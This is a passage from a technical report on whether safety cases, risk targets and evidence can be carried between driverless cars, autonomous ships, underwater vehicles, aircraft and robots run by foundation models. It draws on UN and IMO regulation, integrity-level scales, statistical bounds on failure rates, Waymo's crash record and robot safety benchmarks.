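The UN regulation required another legal step after the June vote. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) told the parties to a 1958 agreement on vehicle rules that the draft would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months. With the 62 parties that CTV News reports, 13 objections would stop it. That seems unlikely, because more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. An official at the UN body in charge expected the regulation to enter into force in January 2027.

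Countries outside that agreement, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for the same requirements under a separate 1998 agreement. In the common approach described in Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer submits a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, and the relevant authority reviews it.

IMO's code organises its requirements into goals, functional requirements and expected performances. For navigation, the goal is safe navigation. One functional requirement is that the system can act to prevent collisions, and one expected performance is that its decisions to change course or speed are timely. A developer could turn these levels into a tree of claims fairly easily. The evidence for the claims comes from simulation, tests of each system and trials at sea. The authority can issue a provisional certificate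 for the sea trials, limited to one area and period.

The code borrows from other sectors. Its list of suitable risk assessment methods includes STPA, a hazard analysis that starts from commands, and IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. The code also requires developers to repeat the affected part of the assessment when an assumption changes. It gives the example of a remote operations centre that is approved to control one ship and then takes on a second.

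The voluntary code is partly a trial. Governments will collect data on its use, and IMO will use the data to develop a mandatory version, which IMO (2026) expects to adopt by July 2030. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) adds that IMO can adopt the mandatory version even if the trial phase is unfinished, and that the planned start in 2032 may be delayed.

Aviation regulators have detailed rules for drones but are only beginning to write them for machine learning. The long-established standard for aircraft software calls for developers to trace code back to requirements, and nobody can do that for the individual weights of a neural network. The European regulator's 2025 proposal covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one, so it does not yet offer a way to certify a learned controller that flies alone. The US regulator's roadmap separates systems that stop learning before they enter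 service from those that keep learning, an issue that Ballingall and colleagues also found unresolved.

None of these rules covers underwater vehicles. IMO invites governments to apply its code to ships below 500 gross tonnage where practicable, which could cover small surface drones but not submerged ones. Germanischer Lloyd, now part of DNV, published class rules for unmanned submersibles, including autonomous ones, in 2009, but they deal mainly with hardware such as pressure hulls. Lloyd's Register has a goal-based code for unmanned marine systems that can cover both surface and underwater craft. Owners generally choose whether to have such vehicles classed, so a developer may prepare a safety case that no authority is obliged to examine.

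### Do goal-based rules transfer only because they contain so little?

A sceptic could object that a rule such as "decisions should be timely" suits every machine because it excludes almost nothing. By contrast, the UN's braking rule for cars uses a formula to set the longest permitted stopping distance, which excludes many brakes but is also impossible for any ship to meet.

The IMO code gives the objection some support. It requires a ship's navigation system to maintain "adequate" awareness of its surroundings, but sets no figure for range, delay or missed detections. Other clauses are more specific, and applying several of them to other machines can test the objection.

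| Clause in IMO's code | Driverless car | Underwater vehicle at depth |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of course or speed are timely | Applies | Applies |
| Each system can detect whether it is within its ODD | Applies | Applies, but is harder to meet without satellite positioning |
| The fallback is defined in advance and can be tested | Applies | Applies |
| People can override the navigation system immediately | Applies if there is a control in the car or a fast link | Cannot be met over a slow acoustic link |
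| A human master is responsible and can intervene | No equivalent role | Nobody can intervene without a link |
| Data are kept for at least 30 days | Applies | Applies if the vehicle comes back |
| The ship follows the COLREGs | Does not apply | Applies only at the surface |

As the sceptic would expect, the vaguest clause transfers easily, and two of the more specific ones don't transfer because they assume a ship with a person in charge. The second and third clauses don't fit the objection, because they apply to all three machines and a developer could easily fail either of them. A controller that keeps operating as normal in fog it was never designed for fails the second. Autosub2's owners would have struggled with the third, since nobody could safely test an emergency ascent under an ice shelf. A general rule can still be demanding if it requires the developer to demonstrate something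 difficult.

The clauses about human control cause problems even for ships. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues from a late draft that the code defines autonomous functions as working without human intervention and then requires humans to oversee them. The adopted text keeps both provisions and requires the crew or remote operators to always be ready to take over, so a developer cannot use the code to argue for an unsupervised ship.

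Regulators say flexible rules can still be strict. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the driving regulation, told AFP that "this regulation is not a compromise on safety." According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark. A manufacturer therefore can't tune a vehicle to a short list of known tests, and has to keep producing evidence after the vehicle is on sale. The IMO similarly lets the developer and the authority agree on the evaluation criteria for each ship.

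This answers the criticism that the rules are empty, but it leaves the important decisions to the reviewers of each safety case, who can be persuaded by a poor one. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Engineers had completed a safety case for the type the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. Developers who import an argument from a sector where it has worked well could easily make the same assumption.

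Two authorities might also accept different evidence for the same claim. UN officials are preparing guidance to reduce this risk for driverless vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft that explains what evidence authorities should expect and is meant to make them apply the rules consistently. The draft includes examples and adds no obligations. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, regards the UN regulations as a starting point and expects them to need continued refinement.

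The vehicle and ship regimes differ in how widely an accepted argument can be reused, even within its own sector. Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer that obtains approval for a vehicle in one participating country can sell it in the others without further checks. An autonomous ship's certificate lapses when the ship changes its flag, and the new flag state may issue another only once it is fully satisfied that the ship complies, even if the hull, software and evidence are all unchanged.

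## Can risk targets and safety evidence be converted between sectors?

A developer who moves an approved component into another sector usually brings a grade for how carefully engineers developed it and a record of how often it has failed. There may not be a fixed factor for converting either one to the new sector.

### Integrity levels on three scales

An integrity level is a grade that sets how rigorously engineers must develop a safety function and how often it may fail. General industry uses safety integrity levels (SIL), carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), and aviation uses design assurance levels (DAL).

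| Scale | Lowest to highest | What decides the grade | Failure limit at the highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL (standard IEC 61508) | 1 to 4 | How much risk the function has to remove | 10<sup>−8</sup> dangerous failures per hour, for a function in continuous use |
| ASIL (standard ISO 26262) | A to D | Severity, exposure and controllability | 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour, for random hardware failures |
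| DAL (airliners) | E to A | Severity of the worst effect | 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour, for each catastrophic failure condition |

The letters run in opposite directions, so A is the lowest grade for a car and the highest for an aircraft.

Engineers choose a SIL by comparing the risk without the safety function to the risk they can accept. Suppose a machine would cause a serious fire once in 10 years without protection, and its operator can accept one in 5,000 years. The protection may then fail at most once in every 500 times the machine needs it, which corresponds to SIL 2.

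For an ASIL, engineers score how badly a malfunction could injure someone (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters (up to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (up to 3). The table in ISO 26262 that converts these scores to an ASIL is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A steering fault that could kill, on a car that is nearly always in a situation where it matters, might score 3 + 4 + 2 because most drivers could hold the car in its lane. A driverless car has nobody to do that, so the last score rises to 3 and the same fault goes from ASIL C to ASIL D.

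In aviation, the assurance level depends mainly on the severity of a failure's effect, but the same severity category can lead to different levels for different aircraft. For an airliner, a catastrophic failure condition normally requires level A and at most one occurrence per billion flight hours. Under US guidance for the smallest single-engine aeroplanes, level C and at most one occurrence per million flight hours are acceptable.

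*Criticality categories across safety standards in different domains* (Blanquart, Astruc and colleagues, 2012) compares criticality grades between sectors. Such a comparison has to start with the kinds of harm each grade covers, and the scales differ most for a machine with nobody aboard. ISO 26262 covers only injury to people, so a fault that leaves an underwater vehicle lost beneath an ice shelf would get no ASIL. IEC 61508 also covers damage to property and the environment, so the same fault could justify a SIL.

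Matching the failure limits doesn't make the grades interchangeable either, because cars spend far more hours in use than airliners. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, a figure quoted in safety data from the robotaxi company Waymo. At an assumed average of 30 mph, that is about 107 billion hours. If every car had a function that failed at exactly 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour, it would fail about 1,070 times a year across the US. If the world's airliners fly 80 million hours a year (also assumed), a failure condition at aviation's limit would occur about once in 12 years.

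These rates also apply to hardware. None of the scales assigns a measured failure rate to software. Instead, the software's grade determines what developers have to do and document. Aviation's software standard lists 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. A carmaker with an ASIL D component may have met many of the 71, but somebody has to check each one.

### One target in several units

Risk targets differ in what they measure as well as in how strict they are. Airliner designers use catastrophic failures per flight hour, and road-safety researchers use crashes or deaths per mile. IMO's guidelines on risk assessment use the annual risk to one person, with a maximum of 1 in 1,000 for crew members and a suggested 1 in 10,000 for new ships. Operators of research submersibles estimate the probability of losing the vehicle on a mission.

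Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, the benchmark used by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Converting this figure into the other units takes several assumptions:

- The car averages 30 mph and carries 1.5 people.
- Of the people who die, 60% are in the car.
- An airliner averages 500 mph and carries 150 people.
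- It has 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit of 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour, and any of them would kill everyone aboard.

| Unit | Human-driven car | Airliner at its design limit | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per vehicle hour | 3.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | Car, by a factor of 46 |
| Risk per hour to one person aboard | 1.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | Nearly equal |
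| Risk per mile to one person aboard | 4.4 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | Airliner, by a factor of 22 |

Depending on the unit, the airliner's limit is much looser than the car's record, about the same, or much stricter. The two columns also show different things, since the car's figure is a record of deaths from all causes and the airliner's is an allowance for equipment failures alone.

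Annual risk depends on how long a person is exposed. Someone who spends an hour a day in the car faces a risk of about 5 in 100,000 a year, which is within IMO's figure for new ships. A seafarer who lives aboard for six months of the year is exposed for 4,380 hours. At the same hourly risk, the seafarer's annual risk would be 57 in 100,000, nearly six times IMO's figure, so a ship designed to the car's hourly target would not meet the IMO target.

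The last conversion, to an underwater mission, changes the kind of harm being counted. A 60 km mission at 1.5 m/s takes 11 hours, and six such missions would cause 0.00002 deaths at the car's rate per vehicle hour. With nobody aboard, that number is meaningful only if it refers to losing the vehicle instead of a death. Autosub3's owner was willing to accept a 10% chance of losing the vehicle on a programme of that size, a risk more than 4,000 times as high. That was a reasonable choice for a machine, but converting the units of a target for people could not have produced it.

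### What a clean record proves

Once a developer has a target in the right unit, testing might show that the machine meets it. If failures occur independently at a constant rate *λ* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *N* hours is *e*<sup>−*λN*</sup>. The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time satisfies *e*<sup>−*λN*</sup> = 0.05, so

*λ* = ln(20)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The table applies this bound to three invented fleets that each complete a year without a failure. The last column gives the total failure-free time each fleet would need to show a rate below 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour, which is the airliner's total for all 100 conditions.

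| Fleet | Hours in a year | 95% upper bound per hour | Time needed to show 10<sup>−7</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cars, 10 hours a day | 3,650,000 | 8.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 8 years |
| 5 ships, 6,000 hours each | 30,000 | 1.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 1,000 years |
| 3 underwater vehicles, 20 missions of 11 hours each | 660 | 4.5 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 45,000 years |

For the ships, a year without failures gives a bound of 0.6 failures per ship per year, which is too high to be reassuring. The underwater vehicles' 60 missions give a bound of 5% per mission. That may be good enough for their owner, who can accept a target that would be far too lax for an airliner.

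The approximation 3/*n* is too crude when the number of missions, *n*, is small. If none of them ended in a loss, the exact 95% upper bound on the chance of loss per mission is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. Autosub3 returned from all six of its missions under the Pine Island Glacier. On that record alone, its chance of loss could have been as high as 39% per mission, which helps explain why its team turned to expert judgement.

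A single failure raises the bound from 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*, and three raise it to about 7.8/*N*. Even the car fleet would need to run for more than 800 years without a failure to show that one failure condition meets the airliner's limit of 10<sup>−9</sup>. This is the main reason integrity levels exist. Where testing cannot show that a function is reliable enough, authorities examine how engineers developed it.

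### When another machine's record counts

Small fleets would benefit most from borrowing evidence. Zhao and colleagues point out that IEC 61508 and the railway standard EN 50129 allow "proven in use" arguments, in which a component's service history supports its approval for a new use. The developer has to show that the component is the same, that its new conditions are close enough to the old ones, and that somebody would have noticed and recorded its failures.

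ISO 26262's version requires 1.2 billion hours without an observable incident for ASIL D. By the arithmetic above, that supports a rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour with 70% confidence. Supporting the same rate with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours, so two sectors could set the same target rate but require different amounts of evidence. The condition about similar use matters more than the number of hours, as the reuse of Ariane 4's software on Ariane 5 showed.

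A proven-in-use argument treats the old and new conditions as either close enough or not, whereas conservative Bayesian inference allows for degrees of doubt. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the assessor starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates them all with the test results. Few people can justify such a detailed belief, and when failures are rare the answer depends heavily on it. Zhao and colleagues need only a simpler statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the design goal has been met". They then use the detailed belief that gives the least favourable answer while still fitting this statement.

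For a clean record, that belief has a simple form. The 90% sits exactly at the design goal *ε*, and the other 10% sits just above the limit *p* that the developer wants to prove, where test driving has the most trouble ruling it out. With prior confidence *θ* and required confidence *c*, the number of miles needed is approximately

*n* = ln[*c*(1 − *θ*)/((1 − *c*)*θ*)]/(*p* − *ε*).

If *p* is the human rate of 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup> deaths per mile, *ε* is a goal 100 times better, and *c* is 95%, a developer who is 90% confident that the design meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the 3/*N* rule. A developer who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. The same formula helps with small fleets. An underwater team that is 90% confident of a loss rate of 1% per mission could support a claim of 5% after 19 missions without a loss, instead of 59.

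After 43 deaths, showing a death rate 20% below the human rate requires about 5 billion miles with the classical method and 79 billion with the conservative method at 90% prior confidence.

Zhao and colleagues then add a second system, which may be the same car in a new city or a new software version in the old one. The assessor states a confidence *φ* that the second system is no worse than the first. With 69 million clean miles already behind the first system, the second needs:

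| Confidence that it is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

In the last row, the new city needs more driving than the old one did. The assessor started in the old city with 90% confidence that the design goal had been met, but starts in the new one with only the belief that it is no worse than the old. Extra driving in the old city eventually increases the amount needed in the new one, because a better record adds weight to the possibility that the old city was unusually easy and the new one isn't. Under these assumptions, an assessor who is less than about 96% confident that the new city is no worse can never skip testing there, whatever happens in the old one.

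Zhao and colleagues do not apply the method across sectors. If a harbour ferry took the place of the second city, the developer would first have to choose a common unit, with the assumptions that involves, and then justify a confidence of at least 96% that the ferry is no worse than the car. The ferry's longer stopping distance, different blind spots and different give-way rules are reasons to doubt this. Such confidence might be reasonable for a computer that does the same job in both vehicles, but the developer mostly has to start the record of the whole vehicle again.

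A developer with little evidence can also begin by deploying vehicles in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for this by Bishop and colleagues. Early stages keep the total risk small, and each period of safe operation supports a somewhat stronger prediction for the next.

### Waymo in the city and on the freeway

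Waymo runs similar cars in several cities and on two kinds of road, so its record is a good test of how well safety evidence transfers within a single sector. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and even the upper 95% confidence limit for a count of 3 is far below 58.

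Waymo acknowledges that deaths alone are too rare for a comparison. If the cars had covered the whole distance without a fatal crash, the 3/*N* rule would give an upper bound of 1.1 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per mile, almost exactly the human rate that Zhao and colleagues use.

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
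| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's rate varies by a factor of 1.7 between areas and the human rate by a factor of 3.4, so much of the variation in the last column comes from the human rate. This is a problem for any target that compares a machine with people, as the new UN rules do. A car with 2.5 injury crashes per million miles would be much safer than the average human driver in San Francisco but more dangerous than the average human driver in Phoenix.

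The comparison with human drivers also depends on which crashes are counted. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles and counted crashes serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than the human rate. San Francisco has the largest reduction in Waymo's own figures but the smallest of the three reductions in the institute's.

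Waymo's comparisons cover only surface streets. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to compare them separately. The record therefore provides no direct evidence about freeways. Waymo does not say whether the 271.3 million miles include any freeway miles, but this makes little difference to the city result. Even if a tenth of the total had been on freeways, without a single injury crash, the reduction on surface streets would still be about 80%.

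Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. In May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides and recalled thousands of vehicles (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, and in a separate incident a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*).

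*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that city service continued at more than half a million rides a week. The department had in effect treated streets and freeways as two systems with separate evidence. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they would not have appeared in a crash record even if it had covered freeways. A car among road workers is dangerous even if it hits no one, so a regulator who waited for the crash rate to rise would act only after someone was hurt.

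Waymo had made corrections after May, but the same kind of failure recurred, which also called into question the belief that the new version was better than the old one. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the accumulated miles. Waymo pools miles across releases because each release has too few on its own, and it uses a separate safety case to judge whether a release is ready.

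Although California's order applied only in California, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo thus applied evidence of a fault more widely than evidence of safety. This is sensible because cars in Phoenix that run the same software probably have the same fault, while years of safe driving on city streets are weak evidence that a car can handle a closed freeway lane.

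California will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Counting closures would show this better than counting miles, because a car can drive thousands of miles without meeting a closure. By the 3/*N* rule, Waymo would need about 300 encounters without an incursion, all with the corrected software, to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 100 closures. It could stage many of these encounters on a test track, but it would then have to argue that the staged closures are enough like real ones.

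## Do robot foundation models carry safe behaviour from one body to another?

Waymo's record comes from one driving system in similar cars, but robot developers now run a single neural network on machines with different arms, hands and legs. If safe behaviour carried over with the network, a developer could install the network in a new robot and keep much of the old specification.

### One network, several bodies

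A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs numerical commands for the robot's motor controllers. It learns largely from demonstrations, which are slow to collect because somebody usually has to steer the robot through each one. Researchers therefore pool demonstrations from many robots.

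Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration that first released results in 2023, combined data from 22 robots. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) credits it with positive transfer, meaning that data from some robots improved the control of others. In 2024 CrossFormer extended the idea to machines that move in quite different ways, using one network to control single and paired arms, wheeled robots, a four-legged robot and a quadcopter. The robots shared most of the network, but different kinds of action had separate output layers, so an output number did not have to mean the same thing for a leg joint as for a gripper.

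Other developers use a shared action format, in which the network specifies where the gripper should go and software for each robot works out the joint angles. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) notes that this hides differences between the joints. That makes tasks easier to learn, but some of the hidden differences matter for safety. If two arms follow the same command and move their grippers at 0.5 m/s, but one has an effective moving mass of 2 kg and the other 10 kg, the first carries 0.25 joules of kinetic energy into a collision and the second 1.25. Their elbows may also sweep through different parts of the room. Some methods instead match the points of contact between robot and object. This assumes that the new robot can reproduce those contacts, but a two-fingered clamp, for example, can't support a bowl the way a hand does.

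*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes one trained network that controls ALOHA (a low-cost two-armed robot), a pair of Franka arms and the Apollo humanoid. The team pooled data from all three and used a training method called Motion Transfer to help the network learn what their movements had in common. In one test, each robot attempted tasks that appeared only in another robot's training data. Networks trained on a single robot's data did poorly, and the pooled network did much better. The humanoid gained most from the other robots' data but less from Motion Transfer, perhaps because its body differs so much from theirs. The team scored progress and success, so the test doesn't show whether careful handling transferred along with the skill.

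Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, also controls a humanoid's legs (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, lists the success rates Google published for one version of the network on several bodies. The Apollo 2 humanoid picked objects off a shelf in 76.3% of attempts and off the floor in 45.7%. The Franka arms succeeded at general picking and placing in 74.2% of attempts.

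A second network, the embodied-reasoning (ER) model, plans the work. It interprets the scene, talks to people, divides a job into steps and calls the VLA to carry out each step. Most of the published safety results concern the ER model, which does not itself move the motors.

### Dangers in the scene, limits of the body

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use "semantic safety" for the many common-sense constraints that nobody could list in full. For example, a robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Their ASIMOV benchmark tested whether models could recognise undesirable instructions. The highest agreement with the benchmark's labels was 84.3%, from a model using a "constitution", a list of rules that another model had generated from images and injury reports.

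*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of common-sense facts about physical safety, including that a box may be too heavy and that a child should not be handed a hot cup of coffee. Of these two, only the coffee rule could stay in a specification unchanged for a different robot body, because it applies to any robot that can carry a cup. Whether a box is too heavy depends on the robot.

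Even for one robot, what counts as "too heavy" may depend on how far the arm is extended. Holding 5 kg at 0.3 m from the shoulder takes about 15 newton-metres of torque, and holding it at 0.8 m takes about 39, excluding the arm's own weight. A shoulder motor that can sustain 25 newton-metres could pick up the load close to the body and then drop it while reaching for a shelf.

### ASIMOV-2.0

Jindal and colleagues built a second version of the benchmark that tests both kinds of knowledge. A model generated test cases from US emergency department reports or from a list of typical robot limits, and human raters supplied the correct answers. The researchers discarded cases on which the raters disagreed too much.

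| Part | What the model receives | Cases | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | A written scene and a possible action | 319 | Name the likeliest injury, its severity and the effect of the action |
| Video | A generated clip of 5 to 10 seconds | 287 | Identify the risk and the last moment to prevent it |
| Constraints | A generated image and the limits of one robot | 164 | Point to objects or places that respect the limits |

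In one constraint task, the robot can carry up to 10 kg in each arm, or up to 20 kg using both together. The model has to estimate the weights from the picture. If it places even one point on an object that breaks these limits, the task counts as a violation.

In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the most likely injury in the written scenes with an average accuracy of 92.3%. The top models scored lower on judging actions, with 74% on whether an action would raise or lower the risk and 66% on how severe the injury would be afterwards. On the constraint tasks, the models tested had violation rates from 38.6% to 75%. Gripper limits accounted for the largest share of Claude Opus 4.1's violations, about 26%, and tied for the largest share of GPT-5's, at 20%. When a prompt described a simple clamp that let unbalanced objects rotate, all three leading models chose an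 unsafe place to grasp.

The gap between 92.3% and these violation rates probably overstates how much worse the models were at reasoning about bodies. The injury question has four answer choices, while a constraint task may require the model to judge every object in the picture correctly. If its errors were independent, a model that judged each object correctly 88% of the time would commit a violation in 40% of pictures with four unsuitable objects.

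Pictures are also harder than text when no robot's limits are involved. Accuracy at recognising risks was 27% lower on video than on text for Claude Opus 4.1, and 40% lower for GPT-5. Some of the constraint errors may therefore have come from misreading the image. Later results in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) support this. They show accuracy on ASIMOV's physical limits separately for text, points and boxes drawn around objects. The Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 model and Gemini 3.0 Flash were both very accurate in text, so much of the remaining difficulty seems to be in locating the right objects.

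### Training a model to check its limits

Jindal and colleagues also tried to reduce the violations. They took Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and made 200 new pairs of constraints and images with the same procedure as the benchmark. They then trained the model in two stages:

1. It learned from worked examples that list every object in the picture, mark each as allowed or not, and only then point to the allowed ones.
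2. Reinforcement learning penalised it whenever a point landed on a forbidden object.

The trained model had the lowest violation rate of all those compared, and its written reasoning was half as long as before. Its general pointing accuracy hardly changed, which makes it less likely that it avoided violations by pointing at very little. The training and test cases came from the same procedure and covered the same kinds of limits, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a kind of limit that wasn't in its training.

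Models without this training also benefited from more time to reason, especially smaller ones. That makes them harder to use in robots, which need quick answers and often have to run a small model on board.

### Gemini Robotics ER 2

Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that by July 2026 scores had improved a great deal on two benchmarks, one for following physical constraints and one for detecting people. The table gives the values from Google's chart, as Utomo reports them.

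| Model | Safety instruction following | Human proximity (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 1.6 had very high text accuracy in April but scored only 47.2% in July, so the July figure probably gives weight to pointing or uses harder tasks. The general-purpose models GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did better at respecting a robot's stated limits than at detecting people nearby, even though what counts as a person doesn't change from one robot to another.

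A score of 97.9% means one failure in about 48 tasks. A safety function that failed that often when needed would reach at best the lowest of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508. Benchmark tasks are also not a sample of any robot's daily work. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), a short document on the model's uses and limits, tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport.

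A robot can detect a person and still stop too late. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work once the area was clear. According to Utomo, the model's streaming interface accepts one image per second. If a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 0.5 m/s, and the robot waits a second for the next image and then takes half a second to stop, the gap closes by about 3 m. A stopping threshold of 1 m would therefore be too short even with perfect detection. A humanoid of average height that lost its balance while stopping could reach another 1.6 m. The threshold has to depend on the robot's speed, delays and shape, as the safe regions of the vehicles discussed earlier do.

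Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written for the previous generation of its models, cautions that a robot's ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It also warns users that the company has not tested its models on every make of robot.

Alongside ER 2, Google introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the planner's decisions about when and how to use the VLA. Parada says the planner should refuse unsafe calls, predict whether a task is possible, and ask for human help when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that it should monitor the surroundings. Predicting whether a task is possible depends heavily on the body, because a shelf that one robot can easily reach may be out of reach for another. The launch posts give no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic and refer readers to a separate safety report.

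### New bodies and old safety tests

Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself. Parada writes that it can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot's shape, sensors and joints are very different. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), its model card, shows how success rose with the hours of data per task on two robots that the model met only in this last stage of training:

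| Robot | With the least data | With the most data | Previous model, most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 6.7% | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| Dexmate | 24.4% | 75.6% | 33.3% |

The safety evidence is narrower. Google DeepMind tracked collisions, quality of motion and responses to unfamiliar situations on specific robots, but the card gives no results. According to the card, the evaluation mainly covered standing two-armed robots and excluded the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control. That scope suits a model intended for two-armed robots, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, the product page for the whole family, advertises the larger VLA as able to control "any type of robot". Tests on standing robots provide no evidence about the risks of mobile ones, such as rolling over someone's foot or falling downstairs.

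Success rates don't show whether a robot behaved safely. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot can complete a task after an unstable grasp, a near miss or excessive force, and can also fail safely, for instance by noticing a problem and stopping. Some researchers therefore measure the forces directly. In one evaluation described in the survey, a trial counts as a failure if the contact force stays above 30 newtons for three consecutive steps, even if the robot finishes the task.

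Learning a skill from a small number of examples is useful, but so few examples can easily leave out rare dangers. If a hazard arises in one task in 1,000, a random set of 200 examples has an 82% chance of containing no instance of it. The network's training data from another robot may include the hazard, but the right response for that robot may not suit the new body.

Google DeepMind recommends several layers of protection: an ER model that judges whether an action makes sense, low-level controllers that handle collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. Only the ER layer could move to another body largely unchanged, although *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) investigates whether several robots could also share a learned safety filter. The ER layer may not always be available, because Google offers ER 2 as an online service. On-Device 2 is meant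 for robots that must work without an internet connection, but it produces only movements. A robot that loses its connection could keep moving without the model that recognises a hot cup near a child, unless its developer has installed another one on board.

### Does knowledge of danger transfer more easily?

Kim and colleagues expect semantic priors, the general knowledge of what things are and which are dangerous, to transfer more readily than physical constraints. They want developers to validate safety again for each new body. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* makes a similar division. Its robots share the parts that interpret a scene and predict what will happen, but each has its own module for stopping distance, footprint, joint limits and the slopes it can cross. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), another survey, adds that weaknesses found on one body often do not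 carry over to another, and that the field has no widely adopted classification of failures for different platforms.

The September 2025 results seem to support Kim and colleagues, though the reservations above about comparing the two tests still apply. The July 2026 scores look less favourable to them, since the general-purpose models did very well with physical constraints. But in these tests the robot's limits are already written into the prompt. A high score therefore shows that a model can apply limits it has been given, but not that it could work out the limits of an unfamiliar body, which is closer to what Kim and colleagues have in mind.

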